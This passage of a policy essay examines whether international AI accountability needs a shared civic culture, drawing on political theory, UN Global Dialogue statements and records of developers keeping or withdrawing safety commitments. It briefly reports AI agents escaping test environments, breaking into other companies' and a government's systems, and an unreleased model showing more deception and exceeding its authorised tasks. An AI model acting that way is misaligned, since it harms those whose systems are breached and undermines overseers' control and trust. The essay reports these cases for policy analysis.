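The Dialogue cannot become anything like the Accord by May, but its co-chairs could send every frontier developer the same few questions beforehand. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write the summary, and nothing in the resolution prevents them from doing this. They could ask, for example, how many of a company's agents had escaped a test environment in the past year and who the company had told. They could then publish the answers in the summary, with a blank beside the name of any company that didn't reply. Governments with frontier developers of their own would probably object, and the co-chairs need those governments to agree on the common understandings, so civil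 groups may have to send the questions themselves.

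## The objection that accountability needs a shared civic culture

Publishing a company's failure to answer a question embarrasses it only if readers think it ought to have answered. Several political theorists doubt that people in different countries agree on such obligations. In their view, citizens can control those in power partly because they share political habits, trust one another and understand one another's arguments. Norway and China share little of this, so a meeting where they question each other's AI developers might settle nothing.

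### What Almond and Verba found

The American political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba made the term "civic culture" famous in *The Civic Culture* (1963). They interviewed about 5,000 people in the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Mexico to find out which attitudes keep a democracy stable. People they called parochials expected almost nothing from national government, subjects obeyed it and used its services, and participants also tried to influence it. A civic culture mixes all three attitudes. Citizens believe they could change what the government does but usually leave it alone, which gives officials room to govern.

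Two of the findings are directly relevant to accountability. About half of the Americans and the British said that most people can be trusted, compared with about a fifth of the West Germans and fewer than one in ten Italians. Three-quarters of the Americans thought they could do something about an unjust national law, but only 38 per cent of the West Germans did. Someone who expects a complaint to achieve nothing probably won't make one, even where the law provides a working complaints office.

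The survey could not show that attitudes cause good government. The British philosopher Brian Barry argued in *Sociologists, Economists and Democracy* (1970) that good government was at least as likely to cause the attitudes, since people learn to expect a hearing when their government listens to them. If culture has to come first, states may wait generations before they can hold one another to account on AI, but if it can come afterwards, they could start now with poor institutions and little trust.

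### Trust, language, solidarity and standards

The objection combines several claims, and its best-known defenders don't all make the same ones. Most of them were writing about democracy, which requires more of people than accountability does.

Robert Dahl, an American theorist of democracy, pointed out that citizens have trouble controlling even their own government's foreign policy. In *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999), he argued that popular control of an international body would require political parties, informed public debate and a common identity strong enough to survive decisions that badly hurt some members. He thought these were very unlikely to develop, and suggested calling international bodies "bureaucratic bargaining systems" instead of democracies. He accepted that countries might still want such bodies for other reasons.

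The British political philosopher David Miller argues, in work that includes *Against Global Democracy* (2010), that people accept losing a vote when they trust the winners to respect their interests and to accept defeat in their turn. Similarly, if an international panel with Chinese members criticised OpenAI, the American government would have to trust the panel to be just as hard on a Chinese developer in future.

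The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka puts the most weight on language, writing in *Politics in the Vernacular* (2001) that "democratic politics is politics in the vernacular". Diplomats and executives can argue in English, but most people can follow and join a political debate only in their own language. Kymlicka therefore doubted that Danes would gain from a stronger European Parliament if it meant a weaker Danish veto, because they could debate in Danish how their government should use the veto. He wanted citizens to control international bodies indirectly, by telling their own governments how to act in them.

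Dieter Grimm, then a judge on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, made a related argument about the European Union in *Does Europe Need a Constitution?* (1995). He thought that the members of a people had to be able to argue with one another, though they did not need common ancestry. This required newspapers, parties and associations that reached everyone, and the Union, with eleven official languages, had hardly any. He argued that a constitution would give European institutions more power without giving them a public that could oversee them.

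Another requirement is solidarity, the willingness to make sacrifices for others, which Miller thinks depends largely on national identity. The philosopher Thomas Nagel reaches a similar conclusion without relying on culture. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), he argues that people owe one another social and economic justice because they live under a state that coerces them in their own name. They owe people outside that state basic humanitarian help and respect for their human rights, but not a fair share of benefits. On this view, a Kenyan could object to an American AI model that injures her, but could not demand an equal share of the income from it.

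Miller also thinks that a self-governing group needs some underlying agreement on ethical principles. This claim poses the most serious problem for accountability, because an account-holder that applies a standard the other party rejects is only expressing disapproval.

### Can institutions come first?

Jürgen Habermas, the German social theorist, replied to Grimm in the same year. He agreed that Europe lacked a public but thought Grimm had mistaken a result of shared institutions for a precondition. Bavarians and Prussians had not always felt responsible for one another either. They came to see each other as fellow citizens through national newspapers, schools, conscription and elections, and a European constitution might do something similar by giving people decisions to argue about together.

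West Germany offers some evidence against this objection, because it acquired a democratic constitution first and much of its civic culture later. According to the political scientist David Conradt, only 7 per cent of West Germans named their political institutions as something they were proud of in 1959, compared with 31 per cent in 1978. However, rapid economic growth helped, and West Germans already shared a language.

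The European record since 1995 is mixed. French and Dutch voters rejected a constitutional treaty in 2005. Turnout in European elections fell from 57 per cent in 1994 to 43 per cent in 2014, while the Parliament gained powers, then recovered to 51 per cent in 2019 and 2024. But in 2020 governments agreed to borrow €750 billion together and distribute a little over half of it as grants, many to poorer members, which would have been hard to imagine when Grimm wrote.

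Even if Habermas was right about Europe, the argument doesn't extend easily to the world, and he doubted that it would. In *The Postnational Constellation* (1998), he expected solidarity between world citizens to be much thinner and to consist mainly of shared outrage at human rights violations. That might be enough for people to condemn an AI system that helps a government hunt down its critics, but probably not for voters in one country to pay for safer AI in another.

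James Bohman, an American philosopher, questions whether accountability needs a single public. In *Democracy across Borders* (2007), he describes many overlapping peoples, each able to start a discussion and get an answer from the institutions that affect it. Nurses in several countries could raise concerns about a faulty diagnostic model even if they agreed about little else. They need the standing to make somebody respond, which the AI texts of 2026 don't give them.

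John Dryzek, a political theorist based in Australia, proposes representing discourses instead of people. A discourse is a shared way of understanding an issue, such as seeing AI mainly as a route out of poverty or mainly as a threat to human control. In *Discursive Representation* (2008), Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer explain how researchers could identify the main discourses by asking people to rank a few dozen statements from "most agree" to "most disagree" and looking for groups who rank them alike. The researchers would then choose somebody from each group to speak for its view. This would stop a forum from treating one country's way of talking as neutral. But a discourse cannot dismiss a representative who speaks for it badly, so the method does more for fair discussion than for accountability.

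Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel give the closest reply to the objection in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* (2006). They agree with Nagel that no world state exists but deny that this leaves only humanitarian duties. Members of the World Trade Organization, for instance, cannot realistically leave it, and its rules affect people's lives. Those people are entitled to have its decision-makers consider their interests and give them reasons. This entitlement goes beyond charity but falls short of equal citizenship. Peers can also hold one another to account by comparing what they do and defending the differences. Cohen and Sabel think a wider public might eventually form around such exchanges.

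Technology has probably weakened the objection's claim about language more than its other claims. Chowdhury's *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation* suggests that language models could summarise arguments across very large groups and show where people agree, as long as the public can oversee the tools. Machine translation already lets a Dane read a Korean newspaper. But in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the Global Dialogue's first day, a scientist speaking for the UN's panel on AI says that current systems serve only a handful of more than 7,000 languages. At least 1,000 more have enough data to build on. For now, the people Kymlicka worried about would still often be left out.

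### What each element of accountability needs

Culture may still matter despite these replies, and how much it matters depends on the promise. Suppose a developer makes two promises to foreign governments: that it will tell them within 15 days whenever one of its agents gains unauthorised access to a computer outside the company, and that its models will respect human dignity.

The parties need little more than a shared text to set the standard for the promise about incidents. They have to define "agent" and "unauthorised access", and hard cases will come up, but they can settle these one at a time and write down the answers. They don't have to agree on why unauthorised access is wrong, so one government may care about its citizens' privacy and another about its own secrets.

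Everyone can also endorse "dignity", but in this case because the text leaves its meaning open. Suppose the developer sells a chatbot that imitates a widow's dead husband. Some people would call this a comfort she is free to choose, while others would say it degrades her and him. If the text defined dignity precisely enough to settle the question, fewer parties would probably sign it.

People disagree about dignity within countries as well as between civilisations. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a ban on "dwarf-tossing", a bar entertainment, ruling that the practice offended human dignity. Manuel Wackenheim, who earned a living by being thrown, argued that dignity consisted in having a job. The two sides shared a civic culture and still needed a court to decide between them. Wackenheim later took the case to the UN Human Rights Committee, which found in 2002 that the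 ban was not discriminatory.

Part of the promise can also be made more exact. In the United Nations transcript *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, says that human oversight must not be a rubber stamp and requires an identified person with the authority, competence, time, independence and power to change or stop a system. An auditor in any country could check whether a hospital has appointed such a person and how often that person has overruled the model, though this would not settle the disagreement about the widow's chatbot.

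Reporting incidents requires shared measurement. Two engineers with opposing politics can find the same intrusion in the same server log. Scientists from nine countries, including China, Finland and Nigeria, produced a common report for the UN panel despite their political differences and presented its findings in Geneva.

The choice of measurements can still favour some parties over others. A speaker in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* argued that those with the most computing power influence which risks get measured and which benchmarks count. A developer might count every break-in at a bank but not test whether a model gives bad medical advice in Swahili. The remedy is to let other countries help choose the measurements, which requires money and representation more than a common culture.

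Inspections can work even without much trust. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. The two states destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991. They shared no civic culture, but they had an exact text, objects that inspectors could count, and a strong interest in avoiding war. Successful inspections didn't create lasting trust, though. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

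The objection is stronger for questions and judgement. Account-holders must decide whether an excuse is good enough, and no text can list every excuse in advance. If the developer says it reported late because the police had asked it to keep quiet, a government that trusts its police may accept this more readily than one that doesn't.

A shared profession can partly replace a shared civic culture. When an airliner crashes, international rules let experts from the country that designed it join the investigation, and pilots and engineers mostly agree on what counts as an explanation. American investigators helped their Chinese counterparts after a Boeing 737 crashed in Guangxi in 2022, killing 132 people. But in 2025 China's aviation regulator declined to publish its findings, saying this could harm national security and social stability.

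That case suggests a limit to Cohen and Sabel's argument. Experts in different political systems may be able to answer one another while the public hears very little. Public accountability also needs journalists who can repeat a question and officials who feel obliged to answer it, and both are much closer to what Almond and Verba studied.

A party will usually impose consequences for a breach if it gains by doing so. A bank may stop using an agent that has broken into a hospital abroad, because the bank could be the next victim. It doesn't need to care about the patients to do this. Solidarity matters much more for breaches of dignity, because the harm often stays with the victims. If a model humiliates migrants at one country's border, a foreign government loses nothing by continuing to buy it. To stop, the government would have to act for the migrants' sake and perhaps pay more for another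 model.

The incident promise therefore needs a text, a common way of measuring, an overlapping interest and some agreement among professionals about which excuses are acceptable. The promise about dignity needs all of these, and also either something closer to a shared civic culture or a court whose rulings people accept even when they disagree with them.

### What governments said in Geneva

Governments' statements at the Global Dialogue in July seem to support the objection. An EJIL: Talk! article found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay did refer to AI grounded in human rights law. The article concludes that jurisdictions disagree about the need for a rights-based approach to AI.

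But the diplomat who read out the group's statement came from Uruguay, which included human rights in its own statement. Uruguay was also the first Latin American country to sign the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, according to MercoPress' *Uruguay signs Council of Europe's Global AI Treaty* (2025). Its civic culture did not change between the two statements, so the group's omission of human rights more likely reflects what so many governments could agree to say together.

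The Group of 77 said more about human rights in May than in July. Its May statement for a preparatory session in New York (Group of 77, 2026) called for AI that "respects human rights" and said that AI's development must be in line with international law. Human rights were on that session's agenda, which made them hard to avoid. The July statement (Group of 77, 2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked mainly for money, technology and skills.

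The table compares these texts with the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) and with speeches from the first and second days. The first day's speeches come from the transcript, and the second day's come from the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The Group of Friends is a set of countries, including China, that promotes cooperation on AI skills and infrastructure.

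| Speaker | Rights and principles | What it wanted others to share, check or provide |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China, May | Human rights, international law | Stronger ways to hold companies accountable |
| Group of 77 and China, July | International law, safeguards against discrimination, sovereignty | Finance, technology and training |
| Group of Friends | International law, non-discrimination, sovereignty | Risk assessment tools and safety testing data |
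| European Union | Human rights law, dignity, freedoms | Timely information across borders |
| Eswatini | Human rights, dignity, respect for different traditions | Rules that auditors can check and remedies that people can use |
| United States | Liberty | Voluntary cooperation between government and industry |
| United Kingdom | Existing principles for trustworthy AI | Common evidence about capabilities and risks |

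Several members of the Group of 77 went further than its July text. El Salvador, Botswana, Qatar, India, Indonesia and Mozambique invoked human rights. Lesotho aligned itself with the group's statement, then asked for oversight and redress wherever AI affects fundamental rights. Eswatini's prime minister wanted algorithms to respect human rights but also warned against pushing humanity towards a single set of values. People who raise the objection tend to see those two positions as opposed.

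Whether a speaker mentioned human rights is a poor guide to the political culture of the speaker's country. China's minister did not mention them, but neither did the American or British speakers, and Almond and Verba had found the strongest civic cultures in the United States and Britain. Japan's statement did not mention them either, although Japan had signed the Council of Europe's treaty in February 2025, more than six months before Uruguay did. Most speakers had only three minutes before the organisers cut off the microphone, so an omission may only reflect the time limit.

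A better argument for the objection is that governments can use the same words and mean different things. Lara Castro pointed out at a consultation in March that paragraph 55 of the UN's Global Digital Compact already bases cooperation on AI on human rights law (*Intervention at the Stakeholder Consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). The Group of 77 praised the Compact in July, so it has endorsed that text too. Türk called human rights law a binding framework and said that people everywhere want peace, safety and a decent standard of living from those in power. Yet Iceland's president, Halla Tómasdóttir, told the Dialogue that countries had not agreed on common standards or practical accountability. Estonia's president called for cooperation "among democratic partners", which suggests that at least one government thinks political culture matters.

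Governments agreed more about information. The Group of Friends wanted to share safety testing data, Cambodia wanted to cooperate on monitoring incidents, and the EU wanted warnings to cross borders quickly. The EU had also asked, in its earlier statement *Consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, for a follow-up mechanism that would turn commitments on human rights into "measurable accountability at national level". These requests are consistent with the idea that incidents are easier to agree on than dignity. But asking for other countries' data is easy, and China and the United States have yet to show that they would share their own.

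### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Reviewers from different countries could judge the same cases. Suppose a French panel and a Chinese panel each read 100 reports about AI systems and decide whether the developer broke its promise. Each finds a breach in half of them. If the panels decided by tossing coins, they would still agree on about 50 cases. A common measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, allows for this:

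κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the panels agree on 90 of the 100 cases, κ is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. If they agree on 60, κ is 0.2.

A low agreement score for dignity alone would not support the objection, because two French panels might disagree just as much, so the organisers would need two panels from each country. If the French panels reach 0.8 with each other but only 0.2 with the Chinese ones, shared culture probably matters. If every pair scores about 0.2, the promise is too vague for anyone to judge. Instructions from governments would turn the test into a measure of loyalty, so the panels would have to work without them.

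How states respond to such judgements would be even more informative. If Miller is right, governments will accept criticism from countries with similar political cultures and reject equally well-supported criticism from others. Evidence against this would include Washington correcting a report because Chinese reviewers had found a mistake in it, or Beijing doing so because American reviewers had. Shared interests could produce the same pattern, since allies also tend to have similar cultures. The most useful cases would therefore be disputes between democracies that compete commercially, and between governments that differ politically but face the same danger.

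If Habermas is right that solidarity can follow institutions, countries that review one another for several years should answer each other's questions more fully and dispute fewer findings. Dahl would look instead at how a government responded to a finding that required a major sacrifice, such as stopping its leading developer's largest training run. Many rounds of cooperative review would not show that a government would accept such a finding. Experiments that bring citizens of different countries together to deliberate can test whether they understand one another's reasons, but those citizens don't have a leading national developer to protect.

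## Whether AI promises have been kept so far

Governments have hardly begun to judge one another's conduct on AI, but outsiders have been judging the companies for several years. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six ways of governing AI and found that developers' voluntary commitments had the weakest design. It included them because they are what governs the most capable models in practice. Their record is therefore a large part of the record of frontier AI governance so far.

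A company can keep a promise because the promise required little, as the enforcement school would suspect, or because the company would have done the same thing anyway. Few of the available studies separate these cases, so the timing of each promise and how much it required have to serve as clues.

### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments: seven in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outside experts attack its models to find weaknesses. A company earned a point only if it had itself published evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed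 on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

Companies did best on marking AI-made sound and images so that people can trace their origin, with an average score of 92 per cent. Half of the companies made no models of that kind and mostly got the points automatically. But the eight that made such models still averaged 84 per cent, more than on any other commitment.

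The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives their average score as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, because it scores Palantir 0 in the text and 100 in a table. Either way, at least ten companies had published nothing that earned a point. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with governments, because both had agreed to let the American AI safety institute test their models.

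A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to disclose the details. In other areas the scores are probably too generous, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step where the wording was vague. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes exploitation harder to detect.

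The scores also don't measure what the commitments changed. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but a company that sells a model would do that anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 per cent and the other ten 41 per cent. The first seven signatories also scored much higher than the eight that followed, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven's business practices already fitted the commitments. OpenAI came first with 25 points, but nobody knows how many it would have earned without signing anything. If it would have earned 20, the commitments would explain only five of its points.

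Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they did about it and whether they would have done it anyway. Anthropic comes closest to this with a web page, *Voluntary commitments*, that describes what it has done about each promise. A company could easily exaggerate how much a promise had changed its behaviour, but critics would at least have a specific claim to challenge.

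### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitment is easier to judge because it was a promise to produce a specific document by a specific date. Sixteen companies promised a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from March 2025, covered frameworks from ten of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. It did not include one from IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu AI.

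The timing of the companies' frameworks suggests that the promise to publish them made a difference. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had announced theirs before the Seoul summit opened, so they were promising something they already had. But Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs in February 2025, as the deadline arrived. Without the promise, six companies in three countries probably would not have published in the same few weeks.

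Some of the companies did only what the deadline required. xAI's framework was a draft that applied to future models, and the company said it would publish a revised version within three months but took six. Neither xAI nor the companies that published no framework faced any consequences. More than a year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and recommended that Mistral publish a full one. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which also requires a framework, but a framework that only regulators see would not fulfil a promise to publish one.

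Companies that met the deadline did not necessarily produce good frameworks either. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) rated twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them scores of 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Most frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and did not specify the capabilities at which the company would stop development. The main purpose of the Seoul commitment was for companies to say when a risk becomes intolerable, so many had published frameworks that left out the most demanding part.

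Participation in the OECD's reporting on the Hiroshima code is a weaker test, because the code has no signatories and a company that doesn't report breaks no promise. Twenty organisations completed the first round in 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or xAI. The published answers are useful to other governments mainly as statements to quote later.

### What the Safety Index adds

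For the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts used public documents and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June. The Index measures how safe a company's practices are, rather than whether it has kept its promises. But seven of the nine companies had signed the Seoul commitments, so the grades allow a rough comparison between signatories and non-signatories.

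| Company | Signed in Seoul | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F |

Signing alone seems to have little effect on a company that was not already inclined to act on its commitment. Z.ai and Mistral signed, but their frameworks got the same grades as those of Alibaba and DeepSeek, respectively, which did not sign. Nine companies are far too few for a firm conclusion, though, and the reviewers attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation.

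The Institute campaigns for strict regulation, and readers cannot see how far its reviewers disagreed because it keeps their individual grades confidential. Its factual findings are therefore more useful here than its letter grades. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

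Over the same period, the four companies and xAI published fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute points out that they did so as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. California now requires what the companies had promised in Seoul. Legal requirements are a more likely cause of the fuller frameworks than the Seoul commitments, but no law required the companies to keep their pledges to pause.

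### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best known of these pledges in September 2023, when it adopted a safety policy that committed it not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, and by the time longer laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models had come out. Anthropic also said that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that some safeguards it might need later could be impossible for one company to build. The company cited a report by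 RAND, an American research institute, which found that full protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME*, in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

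However, the policy states that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

Observers disagree about whether that amounts to breaking it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it does. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, are more forgiving. A footnote in the old policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones, and Williams and Freund had always doubted that the company would pause. They also think the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. But they acknowledge that many people took the commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct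 them. "Withdrawn" is probably a fairer word than "broken", though the difference is small for a rival or a government that had relied on the promise.

Anthropic didn't lower any safeguards already in place, and it promised regular risk reports, which METR has since criticised in detail. It said it would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if all its close competitors could show that they had contained the risk. In other cases, Anthropic decides for itself whether to delay.

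In November, within nine months of the change, the company announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under the old policy, reaching roughly that level would have required it to have stronger safeguards in place or pause, unless it used the footnote. The February text instead requires security research, closer monitoring of its internal AI development, and a risk report that at least one outsider reviews.

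Anthropic had made smaller adjustments before. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed a set of safety tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the same month it first put a security standard into effect, it narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. The longer interval had a sensible justification, since rushing makes tests worse, but a company that writes its own rules can always change a target it has missed.

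The old policy seems to have changed what Anthropic did. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, because it could not launch certain models without them. This is the company's own account, but it is believable, because staff who wanted a launch had to finish the safeguard first. The filters were feasible, and Anthropic says their cost was reasonable. It dropped the promise when it expected the next safeguards to be infeasible and too expensive.

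Very few people were in a position to object. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors. Employees can report violations anonymously, but a change that the board has approved is not a violation. No customer, competitor or government had a right to be consulted. In April, Anthropic allowed the Trust to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, which gives the Trust more information to use if it wants to object.

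Competition doesn't explain everything Anthropic did that winter. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* reports that the company was also resisting the US government's use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the Department of Defense labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic therefore kept one limit despite serious consequences, while it withdrew another that had not yet stopped it from releasing a model. One possible reason is that refusing a customer loses revenue, whereas a pause might have lost Anthropic its place at the frontier.

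### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back. In August it slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, telling Axios that it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Sam Altman presented this as keeping the company's word, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

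After a short delay, OpenAI launched the model in early September as the first it had rated critical for cybersecurity, and reserved its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. Critical is the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework, and reaching it led to extra tests and restrictions but did not prevent the release.

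On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The model could do more complex work with less human help, but Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), said that it had also shown more deception and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

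Any one of several pressures might have been enough to make OpenAI wait, even without a safety promise. Its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it signed the Joint Commitment at the White House the day after the announcement. It also had a commercial reason to wait, because customers don't want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions.

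OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment test that Astra and similar models have to pass before staff can use them internally. OpenAI had therefore accepted, before GPT-6.1 fell short, that a poor result could stop a model, which supports the view that rules mattered. But OpenAI gave up little in this case, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A harder case would be a model that customers loved and that was dangerous mainly to other people, because OpenAI would then have to give up the revenue purely to keep its promise.

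If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 anyway, hardly anyone outside the company could have stopped it. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leadership can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and Just Security points out that the decisions of the board's safety committee are not public. The US government was perhaps the only outsider with real influence. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that earlier in the year, OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request so that officials could assess the model. Other governments would have learned about GPT-6.1's faults from the news or from their own citizens.

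### What governments did with their promises

No study seems to have scored governments on their AI promises the way Wang and colleagues scored the companies, so the evidence on governments comes from separate cases.

Governments have kept some of their early promises. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, they agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks and to develop public bodies that could test models. A large group of scientists has since produced two editions of an International AI Safety Report for them. Britain put an initial £100 million into the body that became its AI safety institute, Canada announced 50 million Canadian dollars for its own, and the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American one. The British and American institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release in late 2024 and published the results.

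The declaration was not the only reason governments set up these institutes. Britain had announced its funding months before the summit, so in November it promised what it was already doing. Canada acted the following spring, so its institute is more likely to have resulted from the summits. These steps also required little sacrifice, because an institute costs a government far less than slowing down its leading developer would, and the work gives its security services useful knowledge.

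Governments have been slower to report incidents. At its first meeting in October 2026, the United States' Super Intelligence Force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up ways to report incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). By then OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems and a foreign government's database. The signatories of the Call for Control had urged governments to share incident reports with one another, but there seems to be no public record yet of the signatories doing so. They may have done so confidentially, in which case other countries would have no way of knowing.

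When the US government has intervened with AI developers, it has generally used its domestic powers. Hiscott and colleagues compare the government's request about GPT-5.6 to an earlier directive asking Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. These steps probably did more to control access than most of the declarations, but the government would have had the same reason to take them even if it had never signed an international commitment.

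### The first deadline of the new promises

Most of the promises made in 2026 are too recent to judge, and few have a deadline. The first real test will come on 31 December, when the first steps under the American Joint Commitment are due.

All six companies may well have a safety team and an external auditor by New Year's Day, but this would be a bigger change for some than for others. Anthropic and OpenAI already have large safety staffs, and before signing the Joint Commitment both had promised to let in outside evaluators, so adding an auditor would be a fairly small step. In June, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. If xAI has a working team and an auditor by New Year's Day, the Joint Commitment will probably deserve much of the credit.

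## Whether review and public criticism change what states do

AI commitments are too recent to show whether review can substitute for penalties. Governments have reviewed and criticised one another for much longer over human rights, money laundering, human trafficking and climate change, and researchers have studied the effects using laboratory games, surveys and decades of data.

### Do agreements change states or only sort them?

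Comparing states that joined an agreement with states that didn't can be misleading, because states tend to join agreements they already mean to keep. Suppose 100 states are considering a rule. Fifty of them favour it, and 90 per cent of these would follow it with or without an agreement. Only 30 per cent of the other fifty would. If forty states from the first group join and ten from the second, 78 per cent of members will follow the rule but only 42 per cent of non-members. The agreement will look effective, although it hasn't changed what any state does.

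The political scientists Beth Simmons and Jana von Stein disagreed about a case of this selection problem. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept Article VIII of its charter, which commits them not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Simmons found that governments that had accepted the article were less likely to impose restrictions, even after accounting for economic conditions. She concluded that the legal commitment constrained them, largely because they feared damage to their reputations.

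Von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the Fund had discouraged countries from accepting the article until they were ready to comply, so much of the difference between the two groups existed before anyone signed. When von Stein used a statistical model to account for traits that nobody can measure directly, such as political will, most of the apparent effect disappeared.

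Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered the same year, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, by comparing signatories with non-signatories that had closely resembled them before signing. They still found that signing reduced restrictions, and they objected that von Stein's result depended heavily on the model's assumptions. But two countries can match on every measured characteristic when only one has a finance minister determined to keep payments free. The exchange didn't settle how much the commitment achieved, but it showed that simply comparing members with non-members exaggerates the effect.

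Studies of criticism can have the opposite bias. Critics usually pick governments that are behaving badly or seem about to, so abuses may follow criticism without being caused by it. Experiments avoid both problems because researchers choose at random who faces a review, but the participants are rarely governments.

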